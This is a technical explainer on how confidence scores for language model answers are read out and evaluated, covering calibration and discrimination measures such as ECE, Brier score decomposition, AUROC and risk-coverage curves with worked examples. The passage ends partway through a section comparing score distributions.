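# How well language models tell their correct answers from their wrong ones

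## What is a language model's confidence in an answer, and how is it read out?

A large language model's wrong answers often read as smoothly as its right ones. Researchers therefore try to give each answer a confidence score, a number meant to be higher when the answer is more likely to be correct. A score can be good in two separate ways. Its values can match how often the answers are right (calibration), and it can rank right answers above wrong ones (discrimination).

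A confidence score can help people decide which answers to check. Someone who has a thousand answers and time to verify a hundred wants to check the ones most likely to be wrong. A score that gives the wrong answers the lowest values is enough for this, even if those values don't match how often the answers are correct. Someone who wants to accept every answer scored above 95% and check the rest needs the values to match as well.

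### Next-token probabilities and post-training

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, a model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A program picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the answer is complete. The program can sample, which means picking tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities. A setting called temperature adjusts these probabilities. At temperature 1, the program samples from the unchanged probabilities, so a model can give two different answers to the same question. Lower temperatures exaggerate the differences, so a token twice as likely as another becomes four times as likely at temperature 0.5. At temperature 0, the program always picks the most likely token.

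Developers first train a model only to predict the next token of a very large body of text. The resulting base model continues text more readily than it answers questions. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) illustrates this with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base model Llama 3.1 405B answers George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and an internet gambling law. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops.

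Post-training is all the training after that first stage. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) keeps the next-token objective but applies it to example prompts paired with good responses, which teaches the model the question-and-answer format. Preference training uses comparisons between responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a separate reward model to those comparisons and then train the language model to score well on it. Direct preference optimization (DPO), as *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes it, skips the reward model and trains on pairs of chosen and rejected responses. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced, replaces the reward model with a program that checks answers, for instance by comparing the solution of a mathematics problem with the known result.

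All these stages change the model's next-token probabilities as well as its style, so a confidence score may behave differently after post-training than it did in the base model. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) trained an open base model with SFT, DPO and RLVR and released the intermediate checkpoints, so outsiders can compare the score's behavior stage by stage.

### One question, five readouts

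"Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010?" is one of the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA, a test of short factual answers that Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, built at OpenAI. The correct answer is Michio Sugeno. Suppose a model gives that answer. (The scores for it below are hypothetical and serve only to show the arithmetic.)

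Answer-token probability is computed from the probabilities the model gives to the tokens in its answer. If the name has four tokens, with probabilities of 0.64, 0.99, 0.97 and 0.99, their product, about 0.61, is the chance that sampling at temperature 1 produces exactly these tokens. Longer answers tend to have smaller products because more probabilities are multiplied, so *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) uses the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which is 0.88 here. In a multiple-choice test, the answer can be a single letter, and its probability needs no averaging.

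The model computes these numbers anyway, so reading them out takes almost no extra computation, but developers can't always access them. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023) documents an interface that returns the logarithm of each output token's probability, along with those of a few likely alternatives. Access to current models is more limited. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers have to remove the request for log-probabilities whenever the model reasons before answering, and reasoning can't be turned off in GPT-6 Astra. According to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, the company's OpenAI-compatible interface ignores the same request. Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware can read every probability.

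To measure P(True), Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, showed the model the original question and its own reply, labelled "Proposed Answer", and asked whether the proposed answer was (A) True or (B) False. P(True) is the probability that the model gives to option (A). In a variant, the prompt first lists five answers sampled from the model, so that "Michio Sugeno" appears alongside other sampled answers. The basic version requires one extra pass through the model and access to token probabilities. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, had access only to text and made a second call in which the model reported a P(True) figure for the fixed answer. That figure is a stated confidence, although it is called P(True).

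A user can get a model's stated confidence by asking for it. Wei and colleagues used a prompt like "Please give your best guess, along with your confidence as a ...", and the reply might be "Michio Sugeno, 90%". The prompt in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) instead gives the model ten phrases to choose from, from "No chance" for probabilities below 0.1 to "Almost certain" for those above 0.9. Asking works in any chat interface and takes a few more tokens or one more call. However, the number is itself generated text, and rewording the request can change it.

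Sampling agreement doesn't require the model to assess itself. The user asks the same question several times at a temperature above zero and counts how often the same answer comes back. If ten samples contain "Michio Sugeno" six times, "Sugeno" once and "Geoffrey Hinton" three times, agreement on Sugeno is 0.7 if both forms of the name count as the same answer, or 0.6 if only identical strings match. Wei and colleagues asked each question 100 times at temperature 1. Meyer and colleagues drew three extra answers and took the share that matched the original, which allows only four possible scores. For long worked solutions, Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, generated ten responses per prompt. On arithmetic problems, they used a follow-up prompt to extract the final number from each response before counting.

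Estimating confidence from repeated samples requires only access to the model's text output, although some services fix the temperature. Ten samples use about ten times as many tokens as one. Reasoning models in the study by Müller and colleagues averaged about 4,200 tokens per response on GPQA, a set of expert-level science questions, so one confidence score can take tens of thousands of tokens.

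The remaining readout is a trained predictor. A researcher collects answers from the model, grades them, and trains the predictor to estimate each answer's grade from the model's internal activations, the numbers its layers compute while processing text. A small classifier of this kind is called a probe. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) averages the last layer's activations over the answer's tokens and fits a logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of its inputs into a number between 0 and 1.

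Kadavath and colleagues instead added an output head to the model and trained it to predict P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer. They sampled 30 answers to each training question. If 20 were right and 10 wrong, the question entered the training set 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with the label "I don't know". They then fine-tuned the whole model together with the new head. Both kinds of predictor need access to the model's internals, so ordinary customers of a closed model cannot use them. Most of the work is in collecting graded questions and training the predictor, and each reading afterwards takes very little computation.

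### Why the five numbers can disagree

The Sugeno answer has scores of 0.61, 0.88, 0.7 and 90%. Three of the four come from the same next-token distribution, but the scores differ because they measure different things.

Answer-token probability is the probability of a particular string of words. A model may put nearly all its probability on the right person but divide it among "Sugeno", "Michio Sugeno" and "Professor Michio Sugeno", so that each version gets a modest score. The score also depends on the text before the answer. Kim and Kang scored the same fixed answer after a bare question and after the prompt that had originally produced it. They treat the choice of context as part of the measurement, because in any context other than the original, the score describes an answer that the model did not produce there.

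Sampling agreement avoids the wording problem if it counts answers with the same meaning as the same answer. It measures how consistently the model gives that answer. Because every sample comes from the same weights, a misconception in those weights can appear in every sample and receive the highest confidence score.

P(True) measures a model's confidence in the claim itself. Kadavath and colleagues point out that a model may be overconfident about claims it generated, and may more easily reject an error from another source. The weakness of their trained P(IK) head is that it may learn how hard questions are in general, which helps with prediction but is not information about what this particular model has stored.

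Stated confidence is the hardest to interpret. Meyer and colleagues caution that it may be a learned habit of speech, such as writing "90%" after an answer. But *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) traces the stated number to a representation that forms while the model is producing the answer, before any request for a rating, and that holds information beyond the token probabilities. Both accounts could be partly true, and under either one, stated confidence can differ from answer-token probability.

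Tran measured stated confidence, answer-token probability, P(True) and a probe's score in the same conversations while varying the user's follow-up message, and found that different messages changed different scores. He argues that the four therefore cannot all be estimates of one underlying confidence. This result is a good reason not to substitute one readout for another, but it is weaker evidence that they have nothing in common, since four scores with different distortions could still partly reflect the same quantity.

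### Confidence before and after answering

A user can also ask a model for its confidence before it answers. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) gives the model a problem and asks for the likelihood of solving it correctly, with the instruction "Do not solve it at all". For post-answer confidence, it gives the model the problem and the model's answer, and asks for the probability that the answer is correct. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) calls pre-answer confidence "feeling of knowing" (FOK) and post-answer confidence "judgement of learning" (JOL), terms from the psychology of memory.

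*CALIBER* (2026) stresses that confidence before answering and confidence in a given answer are different quantities. Before the answer, the score can depend only on the question. If the model gives the correct answer, Michio Sugeno, in seven samples out of ten, the ideal score is 0.7, whatever it answers next. After the answer, the ideal score is 1 if the model said "Michio Sugeno" and 0 if it said "Geoffrey Hinton". P(IK) is a score of confidence before answering, since its training target is the share of sampled answers that are correct. That share can mislead when random guesses are often correct. For example, a model asked to name a composite integer between 1 and 100 would be right about three times in four by picking numbers at random, an example Kadavath and colleagues credit to Owain Evans.

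Answer-token probability and P(True) require an answer. Stated confidence and trained predictors can be used before or after the model answers, and using them before is faster. In *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026), a trained predictor that read only the prompt took 25 to 44 milliseconds to produce a score, compared with tens to hundreds of seconds when it had to wait for the full response. An application can use the early score to decide whether to decline the question, look something up or allow more computation.

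### Marking answers right or wrong

Every test of a confidence score requires judging whether each answer is correct, which takes some work when the answers are free text. SimpleQA makes this easier by including only questions that have a single, indisputable answer and for which a second person independently arrived at the same answer.

The simplest grader is a string comparison. TriviaQA, an older set of trivia questions, lists several accepted spellings for an answer, and a program checks the model's reply against them, ignoring capitalization and articles. Tran uses a looser rule, as do Kim and Kang, which also accepts a reply that contains the reference answer or is contained in it. This rule accepts "It was Michio Sugeno", but Tran notes that it also accepts "Norman Rockwell, not Edward Hopper" when the right answer is Hopper. For multiple-choice and arithmetic questions, the program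 only has to compare a letter or a number.

Wei and colleagues used another language model to grade each reply against the reference answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. A reply that names two people counts as incorrect even if one of them is right. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) keeps these grades but revises the grader's instructions, because current models tend to surround a short answer with a lot of other text. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) has a fourth grade, partially correct, for replies such as "25" where the reference is "24.8".

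Most measures of confidence need each answer to be marked right or wrong, so researchers have to decide how to mark partial answers and whether to count "I don't know" as an error or exclude it. Graders also make mistakes, which can distort the final figures, so Meyer and colleagues read every answer their program had marked wrong. Kim and Kang add that the confidence score and the verdict must refer to the same answer, a requirement that is easy to violate by accident. A researcher who compares the token probability of the reference answer with a verdict on what the model wrote is not measuring the model's confidence in the answer that was graded.

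## How are calibration and discrimination measured?

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) that most benchmarks already supply the confidence scores and right-or-wrong marks needed to measure calibration and discrimination. But they found no calibration figures in nine developers' reports on recent models, including those for GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

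Ten hypothetical answers illustrate how the measures work. Six are right, with confidences of 95, 95, 90, 90, 85 and 80%. Four are wrong, with confidences of 90, 85, 80 and 70%. Mean confidence is 86% and accuracy is 60%, so the model is overconfident by 26 percentage points on average.

| Confidence | Right | Wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2 | 0 | 100% |
| 90% | 2 | 1 | 67% |
| 85% | 1 | 1 | 50% |
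| 80% | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 70% | 0 | 1 | 0% |

### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

A reliability diagram plots the last column of this table against the first. Each point is a group of answers with similar confidence, with the group's mean confidence on the horizontal axis and its accuracy on the vertical axis. If the model is perfectly calibrated, every point lies on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence. In the example, the point at 95% is slightly above the diagonal and the other four are below it. A point based on one or two answers is weak evidence, so Müller and colleagues print the number of answers in each group on their diagrams.

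Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number. For each group, take the gap between mean confidence and accuracy, ignore its sign, and weight it by the group's share of all answers:

ECE = sum over groups of (share of answers in the group) × |accuracy − mean confidence|

In the example, the gaps are 5, 23.3, 35, 30 and 70 points, for groups of 2, 3, 2, 2 and 1 answers. Weighted by group size, they average 28 points, which gives an ECE of 0.28. This is more than the average overconfidence of 26 points because the underconfidence at 95% adds to the total instead of cancelling part of it.

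Confidence scores usually aren't limited to five round values, so researchers divide the range from 0 to 1 into bins, often ten or fifteen of equal width. The ECE depends on how they define these bins. With ten bins, the example's ECE is 0.26 if a score of exactly 90% goes into the top bin with the 95% scores, and 0.28 if it goes into the bin below. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (Wang, Khalid and colleagues, 2026) uses the second convention.

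Wide bins can hide miscalibration, since overconfident and underconfident answers in the same bin cancel out. Narrow bins hold few answers, so chance variation in accuracy looks like miscalibration. *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) describes this as a trade-off between bias and variance. The number of bins can also affect a comparison between confidence scores. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026), Ghosh, Kumar and Garg computed several such scores for the same 842 questions, using small Qwen2.5 models. With fifteen bins, stated confidence had an ECE of 0.037, against 0.050 for a score from a probe that predicts whether repeated samples will agree. With ten bins, the figures were 0.033 and 0.034, so the advantage almost disappeared.

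In simulations, *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) found that bins holding equal numbers of answers gave estimates closer to the true calibration error than bins of equal width. It also found that the best number of bins depends on the number of answers. Other methods smooth the data instead of binning it. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) uses one of these, SmoothECE, which doesn't require choosing bins.

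Stated confidence is awkward for any of these methods because models repeat a few round numbers. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models for a confidence from 0 to 100, and each model's three most frequent values covered between 78% and 92% of its answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100 for 68% of its answers, and 79% of those answers were right. That 21-point gap, weighted by 68%, contributes 0.14 of the model's ECE of 0.15, so the ECE mostly describes calibration at a single confidence value.

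### The Brier score and its three parts

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, and computing the score requires no bins. A right answer at 95% confidence contributes 0.05², or 0.0025, and a wrong answer at 90% contributes 0.9², or 0.81. The ten answers have a Brier score of 0.275.

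Suppose an answer has probability q of being right and receives confidence p. Its expected contribution to the Brier score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which simplifies to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). Only the first term depends on p, and it is smallest when p equals q, so reporting the true probability gives the best expected score. Statisticians call a measure with this property a proper scoring rule.

Weather forecasters have long split the Brier score into three parts. Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, gives a short derivation that compares three sets of scores for the same events. For the ten answers, they are:

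- the model's own scores, with a Brier score of 0.275
- recalibrated scores, which replace each confidence with the accuracy of its group (95% becomes 100%, 90% becomes 67%, and so on), with a Brier score of 0.167
- a constant score of 60%, the overall accuracy, with a Brier score of 0.240

The calibration term, 0.108, is the Brier score of the model's own scores minus that of the recalibrated scores. It equals the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups, weighted by their size, and is zero for perfect calibration. Forecasters call this term "reliability". The resolution term, 0.073, is the Brier score of the constant score minus that of the recalibrated scores. It measures how far the groups' accuracies are from the overall accuracy, so higher is better. The uncertainty term, 0.240, is the Brier score of the constant score. It depends only on the model's accuracy,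 a, and equals a(1 − a). The model's Brier score is calibration minus resolution plus uncertainty, or 0.108 − 0.073 + 0.240 = 0.275.

The uncertainty term makes Brier scores hard to compare between models with different accuracies. A model that is right 95% of the time and always gives a confidence of 95% has a Brier score of 0.048, far better than the 0.275 in the example, even though its confidence doesn't separate its right answers from its wrong ones at all.

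Resolution is similar to discrimination but not identical. A model that gave 10% confidence to all its right answers and 90% to all its wrong ones would rank every wrong answer above every right one. Its resolution would still be as high as possible, because the two groups' accuracies would be 100% and 0%.

When researchers put different scores in the same bin, the three terms of the split no longer add up exactly to the Brier score, as Siegert explains. With very few answers per group, recalibration also fits chance variation, which makes the figure of 0.167 above too optimistic. A fair test would choose the new values on one set of answers and apply them to another.

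### ROC curves and AUROC

Measures of discrimination start from a confidence threshold. Suppose a user accepts every answer at or above the threshold and rejects the rest. With correct answers as the positive class, the true positive rate is the share of correct answers the user accepts, and the false positive rate is the share of wrong answers the user accepts. At a threshold of 90%, the user in the example accepts four of the six correct answers and one of the four wrong ones, for rates of 67% and 25%. Lowering the threshold to 85% raises the rates to 83% and 50%.

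The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold. Random scores give a diagonal line on average. A perfect ranking gives a curve through the top left corner, where the user accepts all the correct answers and none of the wrong ones. AUROC is the area under this curve.

This area, the AUROC, is also the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) describes it as how often you would win a bet that the correct answer has the higher confidence.

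The example has 6 × 4 = 24 such pairs, which are easy to count by hand:

| Wrong answer | Correct answers above it | Ties | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| 80% | 5 | 1 | 5.5 |
| 85% | 4 | 1 | 4.5 |
| 90% | 2 | 2 | 3 |

The total is 19 points out of 24, so AUROC is 0.79. A randomly chosen correct answer outranks a randomly chosen wrong one about four times in five, yet one of the three answers given 90% confidence is wrong.

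### Good calibration without discrimination

The model in the example is overconfident by 26 points on average, so an obvious fix is to subtract 26 points from every score. Another is to give every answer a confidence of 60%. The table shows the effect of each, with ECE calculated by grouping identical scores.

| Scores | Mean confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 86% | 0.28 | 0.275 | 0.79 |
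| 26 points subtracted | 60% | 0.14 | 0.207 | 0.79 |
| 60% for every answer | 60% | 0 | 0.240 | 0.5 |

Subtracting 26 points removes the average overconfidence and leaves AUROC unchanged. ECE falls only to 0.14, because the two answers lowered from 95% to 69% are both right, and the wrong answer that was at 70% is still at 44%. Giving every answer 60% brings ECE to 0, but all 24 pairs become ties, so AUROC is 12/24, no better than chance. A user with time to check only four answers could not use these scores to choose which four. The Brier score is best for the middle row, because its scores are better calibrated than the original ones and still carry information about individual answers.

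Likewise, a weather forecaster who gives the long-run frequency of rain as the forecast every day is well calibrated but of little help to anyone deciding whether to take an umbrella. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) notes that calibrated forecasts are easy to produce if they don't have to be informative.

Scores don't have to be exactly constant for this to happen, because ECE is low whenever nearly all of them are close to the model's accuracy. Wang and colleagues warn that uniformly high confidence can give a deceptively low ECE when accuracy is high. For this reason, Müller and colleagues show reliability diagrams alongside ECE. They found that many instruction-tuned models give nearly constant token probabilities.

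The models got 28% of Ghosh, Kumar and Garg's 842 questions right. The researchers recalibrated all the scores before comparing them, and in nine of the ten combinations of model and question set, the recalibrated stated confidence never rose above 50%. The figures below use ten bins.

| Score | ECE | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.033 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Probe | 0.034 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
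| Sampling agreement | 0.068 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

Sampling agreement had the best Brier score despite having the worst ECE, because its resolution was twice that of stated confidence. Comparing ECE alone would have favored the least informative of the three scores. The models are small by current standards, so the table is better evidence about the measures than about how these scores compare in stronger models.

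Researchers disagree about whether calibration or discrimination matters more. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC harder to interpret and less useful in deployment than calibration measures, because it doesn't test whether confidence matches accuracy. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) chose AUROC for *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*. They argue that stated confidence is often on the wrong scale and that agreement among a few samples can take only a few values, so calibration measures would penalize both for problems unrelated to ranking.

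There is a good argument for Del and colleagues' choice when the aim is to compare scores. In their notes on weather forecasts, Zhu and Ebert explain that statistical correction can in principle always repair calibration but cannot improve resolution. However, the correction requires graded answers to similar questions. A user who has none must use the numbers uncorrected, so calibration matters as much to that user as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense say.

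### Why rescaling leaves AUROC unchanged

Subtracting 26 points is an example of a strictly increasing rescaling, a function f for which f(a) is greater than f(b) whenever a is greater than b. Such a rescaling doesn't change whether a correct answer scores higher than, lower than, or the same as a wrong one. All 24 comparisons have the same results as before, so AUROC is the same. Taking square roots or logarithms of the scores doesn't change it either.

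The function must be strictly increasing and the same for every answer. If a developer replaces the scores with two labels, "high" for 90% and above and "low" for the rest, no pair of answers reverses order, but many pairs become ties, and AUROC in the example falls from 19/24 to 17/24, or 0.71. Histogram binning recalibrates scores by giving all the answers in a bin the same value, which removes any ranking within the bin. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, advise against it for this reason.

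### The temperature exception

The most common way to recalibrate a classifier's probabilities is temperature scaling. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found it the simplest and fastest of the methods it tested and often the most effective. The developer uses graded examples to choose a temperature T, then divides the model's logits, the raw values from which it computes its probabilities, by T. This has the same effect as raising each probability to the power 1/T and dividing by the new total so that the probabilities sum to 1. A temperature of 0.5, for instance, squares each probability before the division.

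*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* and *EpiCaR* (2026) describe AUROC as unaffected by temperature. This is true when there are only two options. If one has probability p, the other has 1 − p, so the first option's probability after temperature scaling depends only on p and rises with it. P(True) behaves this way if "True" and "False" are the only options.

With three or more options, the result also depends on how the remaining probability is divided. Take two multiple-choice questions, each with three options, and use the probability of the top option as the confidence score:

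| Question | Probabilities | Top probability | Top probability at half the temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50, 0.49, 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| B | 0.48, 0.26, 0.26 | 0.48 | 0.63 |

For question A, the squares are 0.2500, 0.2401 and 0.0001, and the first is 51% of their sum. For question B, they are 0.2304, 0.0676 and 0.0676, and the first is 63%. Squaring barely separates the top two options in question A because they are almost equally likely. In question B, each of the other options is about half as likely as the top one, and squaring reduces that ratio to less than a third. Question B therefore ends up with the higher confidence, although question A had it before the change. The model's answers stay the same because squaring doesn't change the order of the options within each question. But if the answer to A is right and the answer to B is wrong, this pair changes from a win to a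 loss in the AUROC count.

*Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (2025) gives a similar example with four options and three images. The images rank A, B, C at the original temperature; B, A, C at 0.3; and A, C, B at 3.

The practical effect varies. *Cross-Entropy Is Load-Bearing* (2026) reports that raising the temperature to about 15, an extreme value, reduced the mean AUROC of a group of trained classifiers from 0.841 to 0.789. Rabanser and Papernot found that ordinary temperature scaling consistently improved ECE in classifiers that sort images into 100 categories, but made little difference to how well the scores separated right answers from wrong ones. Temperature scaling is therefore unlikely to repair a poor ranking, though a careful comparison of AUROC figures should use the same temperature throughout.

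### Risk-coverage curves

Some systems can decline to answer, perhaps passing difficult questions to a person. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) describes such a system by its coverage, the share of questions it answers, and its selective risk, usually the share of those answers that are wrong. Raising the confidence score required to answer reduces coverage and, if the scores are informative, usually reduces risk. The risk-coverage curve plots risk against coverage for every threshold.

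| Lowest confidence accepted | Coverage | Risk | Risk with a perfect ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 90% | 50% | 20% | 0% |
| 85% | 70% | 29% | 14% |
| 80% | 90% | 33% | 33% |
| 70% | 100% | 40% | 40% |

The last column follows from a formula that Rabanser and Papernot use as their benchmark. A model with an accuracy of 60% and a perfect ranking can answer 60% of the questions without an error. Above that coverage, its answers include wrong ones, and its risk at coverage c is 1 − 0.6/c. The risk at full coverage depends only on accuracy, so no ranking can reduce it.

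The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) summarizes the curve in one number, and lower is better. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) calculates it by sorting the answers from most to least confident, finding the error rate for the first answer, the first two, the first three and so on, and averaging these rates. With ties in random order, the example's expected AURC is 0.21, compared with 0.11 for a perfect ranking and 0.40 for a random one.

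Errors at the top of the list have a very large effect on this average. With ten answers, an error in first place adds 0.29 to AURC and an error in last place adds 0.01. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) considers this effect excessive and proposes counting accepted errors as a share of all questions, including those the system declines. The area under the resulting curve, AUGRC, depends only on AUROC and accuracy (a):

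AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × a(1 − a) + ½(1 − a)²

For the ten answers, AUGRC is 0.13, compared with 0.20 for random scores. The formula shows that, at a fixed accuracy, a higher AUROC always means a lower AUGRC. It doesn't always mean a lower AURC, so which of two scores ranks higher can depend on the measure a researcher reports.

A developer still has to choose a threshold, and the choice depends on how bad an error is. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), a correct answer gains 1 − τ points, an error loses τ points, and declining to answer scores zero, where τ is between 0 and 1. An answer with a probability q of being right scores q − τ on average, so the system should answer when q is greater than τ.

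If τ is 0.6 and the system in the example answers whenever its original confidence is above 60%, it answers all ten questions. Six answers are right and four are wrong, which gives an average gain of zero. After the developer subtracts 26 points from every score, the same rule accepts only the five answers that were originally at 90% or above. Four of them are right, and the average gain is 0.10 per question. AUROC is 0.79 in both cases, but the rule produces a gain only with the better calibrated scores.

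## What does an AUROC of 0.8 say about a model's knowledge of its own errors?

An AUROC of 0.8 means that if we pair every right answer with every wrong one, the right answer has the higher confidence in four out of five pairs.

An AUROC of 0.8 doesn't mean that the model spots 80% of its errors or judges 80% of its answers correctly. Cook (2007), in *Use and Misuse of the Receiver Operating Characteristic Curve in Risk Prediction*, gives doctors a similar warning about AUROC, which medical papers often call the c statistic. A model can judge 80% of its answers correctly without any insight into its errors. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) describes a model that is right 80% of the time and answers "yes" whenever asked whether it was right. Its verdicts are correct 80% of the time, but it finds none of its errors, and its AUROC is 0.5.

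AUROC is based on pairs of answers, one right and one wrong, but a user sees one answer with one score. Deciding whether to trust that answer requires a threshold, which AUROC doesn't provide. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026) tested models on specialist exam questions and case descriptions. One of them, Microsoft-Decision-1, had an AUROC of 0.811 and an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.331. It ranked its answers fairly well, but a doctor who accepted every answer with a score above 90% would have been badly misled about how often those answers were right.

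### Turning 0.8 into a checking policy

Suppose a user checks every answer that scores below some threshold. The share of errors this catches depends on how the scores of right and wrong answers are distributed. A common starting assumption, from the psychology of perception, is that both sets of scores follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation, and that the right answers have the higher mean.

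Let d be the distance between the two means, in standard deviations. The difference between a random right score and a random wrong score is then also normal, with mean d and standard deviation √2, so

AUROC = Φ(d/√2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. An AUROC of 0.8 corresponds to a separation of 1.19 standard deviations.

If the user is willing to flag 10% of the right answers, the threshold goes 1.28 standard deviations below the mean of the right answers. That is 0.09 standard deviations below the mean of the wrong answers, so it catches about 46% of the errors. To catch 90% of them, the user has to raise the threshold to 1.28 standard deviations above the mean of the wrong answers, which also flags about 54% of the right answers.

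| AUROC | Separation | Errors caught when flagging 10% of right answers | Right answers flagged when catching 90% of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 10% | 90% |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 46% | 54% |
| 0.9 | 1.81 | 70% | 30% |
| 0.95 | 2.33 | 85% | 15% |

At an AUROC of 0.8, the user misses more than half of the model's errors unless they recheck many correct answers. Small gains near the top of the scale can make a large difference. Going from 0.9 to 0.95 halves the share of errors the user misses at the same false-alarm rate.

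### The effect of the error rate

AUROC compares right answers with wrong ones and ignores how many there are of each. The results of checking depend heavily on those numbers. Here is the same policy, with an AUROC of 0.8 and 10% of right answers flagged, applied to two sets of 1,000 answers:

| | 100 wrong answers | 500 wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers flagged | 90 | 50 |
| Wrong answers flagged | 46 | 232 |
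| Share of flagged answers that are wrong | 34% | 82% |
| Wrong answers missed | 54 | 268 |
| Error rate among the rest | 6.2% | 37% |

Among the answers the user accepts without checking, the error rate falls from 10% to 6.2% in the first set and from 50% to 37% in the second. An error rate of 37% is still far too high for most purposes.

Both results follow from how a flag, or its absence, changes the odds that an answer is wrong. The policy flags 46% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones, so a flag multiplies those odds by about 4.6, and the absence of a flag multiplies them by 54/90, or about 0.6. For an unflagged answer, odds of 1 to 9 become 0.6 to 9, a 6.2% probability of error, and even odds become 0.6 to 1, or 37%. The factor is the same in both cases, so the probabilities differ only because the starting odds do.

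A user with a fixed amount of time can instead check the least confident answers first. Of the hundred least confident answers in the first set, about 38 are wrong, compared with 10 in a random hundred. In the second set, about 91 are wrong, compared with 50. Even a mediocre ranking makes checking much more productive, but after the user has checked those hundred answers, about 62 errors remain in the first set and 409 in the second.

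When errors are very rare, most flags are false alarms. In *Decision and System One models in rheumatology*, GPT-6 Luna made only four errors on the Spanish version of the exam questions and four on the English version. Flagging every answer to which the model gave a probability below 0.90 sent 37 Spanish and 45 English answers for review, of which three and four were wrong. This caught seven of the eight errors, but more than nine in ten flagged answers were right, partly because the model was underconfident.

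A developer might prefer to guarantee a certain accuracy among the answers the system accepts without review. Brom and Weigang (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, tested such guarantees on models that choose from a list of options and give each a probability. AUROC ranged from 0.80 to 0.96. When they chose a threshold that appeared to meet the target on a labelled sample, the guarantee failed in 147 of 190 evaluations. It held in all 190 when they used Learn then Test, a procedure that accepts a threshold only if it passes a statistical test on the sample.

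That guarantee depends on later questions resembling the sample. Brom and Weigang used English text to set a threshold for one model that would guarantee 95% accuracy, but the guarantee held in only 8 of 51 other language versions. A new language can change the error rate as well as the scores, and the two sets of 1,000 answers show that a change in the error rate can break the guarantee even if AUROC stays the same.

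### Different curves with the same area

The figures of 46% and 54% assume normal distributions with equal variance. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) provides data for testing that assumption. Cacioli gave 5,000 TriviaQA questions to four small open-weight models and used the average log-probability of the answer's tokens as the confidence score. For three of the models, he reports the accuracy on the more confident half of the answers. The last column shows what the equal-variance assumption predicts for this accuracy from each model's overall accuracy and AUROC alone.

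| Model | AUROC | Accuracy, all answers | Accuracy, top half | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B base | 0.847 | 47.8% | 74.0% | 74.3% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.833 | 58.4% | 82.8% | 82.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B-Instruct | 0.760 | 62.7% | 80.1% | 80.4% |

The predictions are within half a percentage point, so the assumption works well for a threshold in the middle of the scores. It is less reliable near the ends, where the user catches only the most obvious errors or nearly all of them.

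Cacioli found that normal distributions fit the scores of all four models well, but that their widths differed. The standard deviation of the wrong answers' scores was 0.78 times that of the right answers' scores in Mistral-7B-Instruct, and 1.18 times in the Llama-3 base model. The table below applies these ratios to a score with an AUROC of exactly 0.8 and adds two artificial scores with the same AUROC. In one, 60% of the wrong answers score below every right answer, and the rest are mixed randomly with the right ones. In the other, 60% of the right answers score above every wrong answer, and the rest are mixed randomly with the wrong ones.

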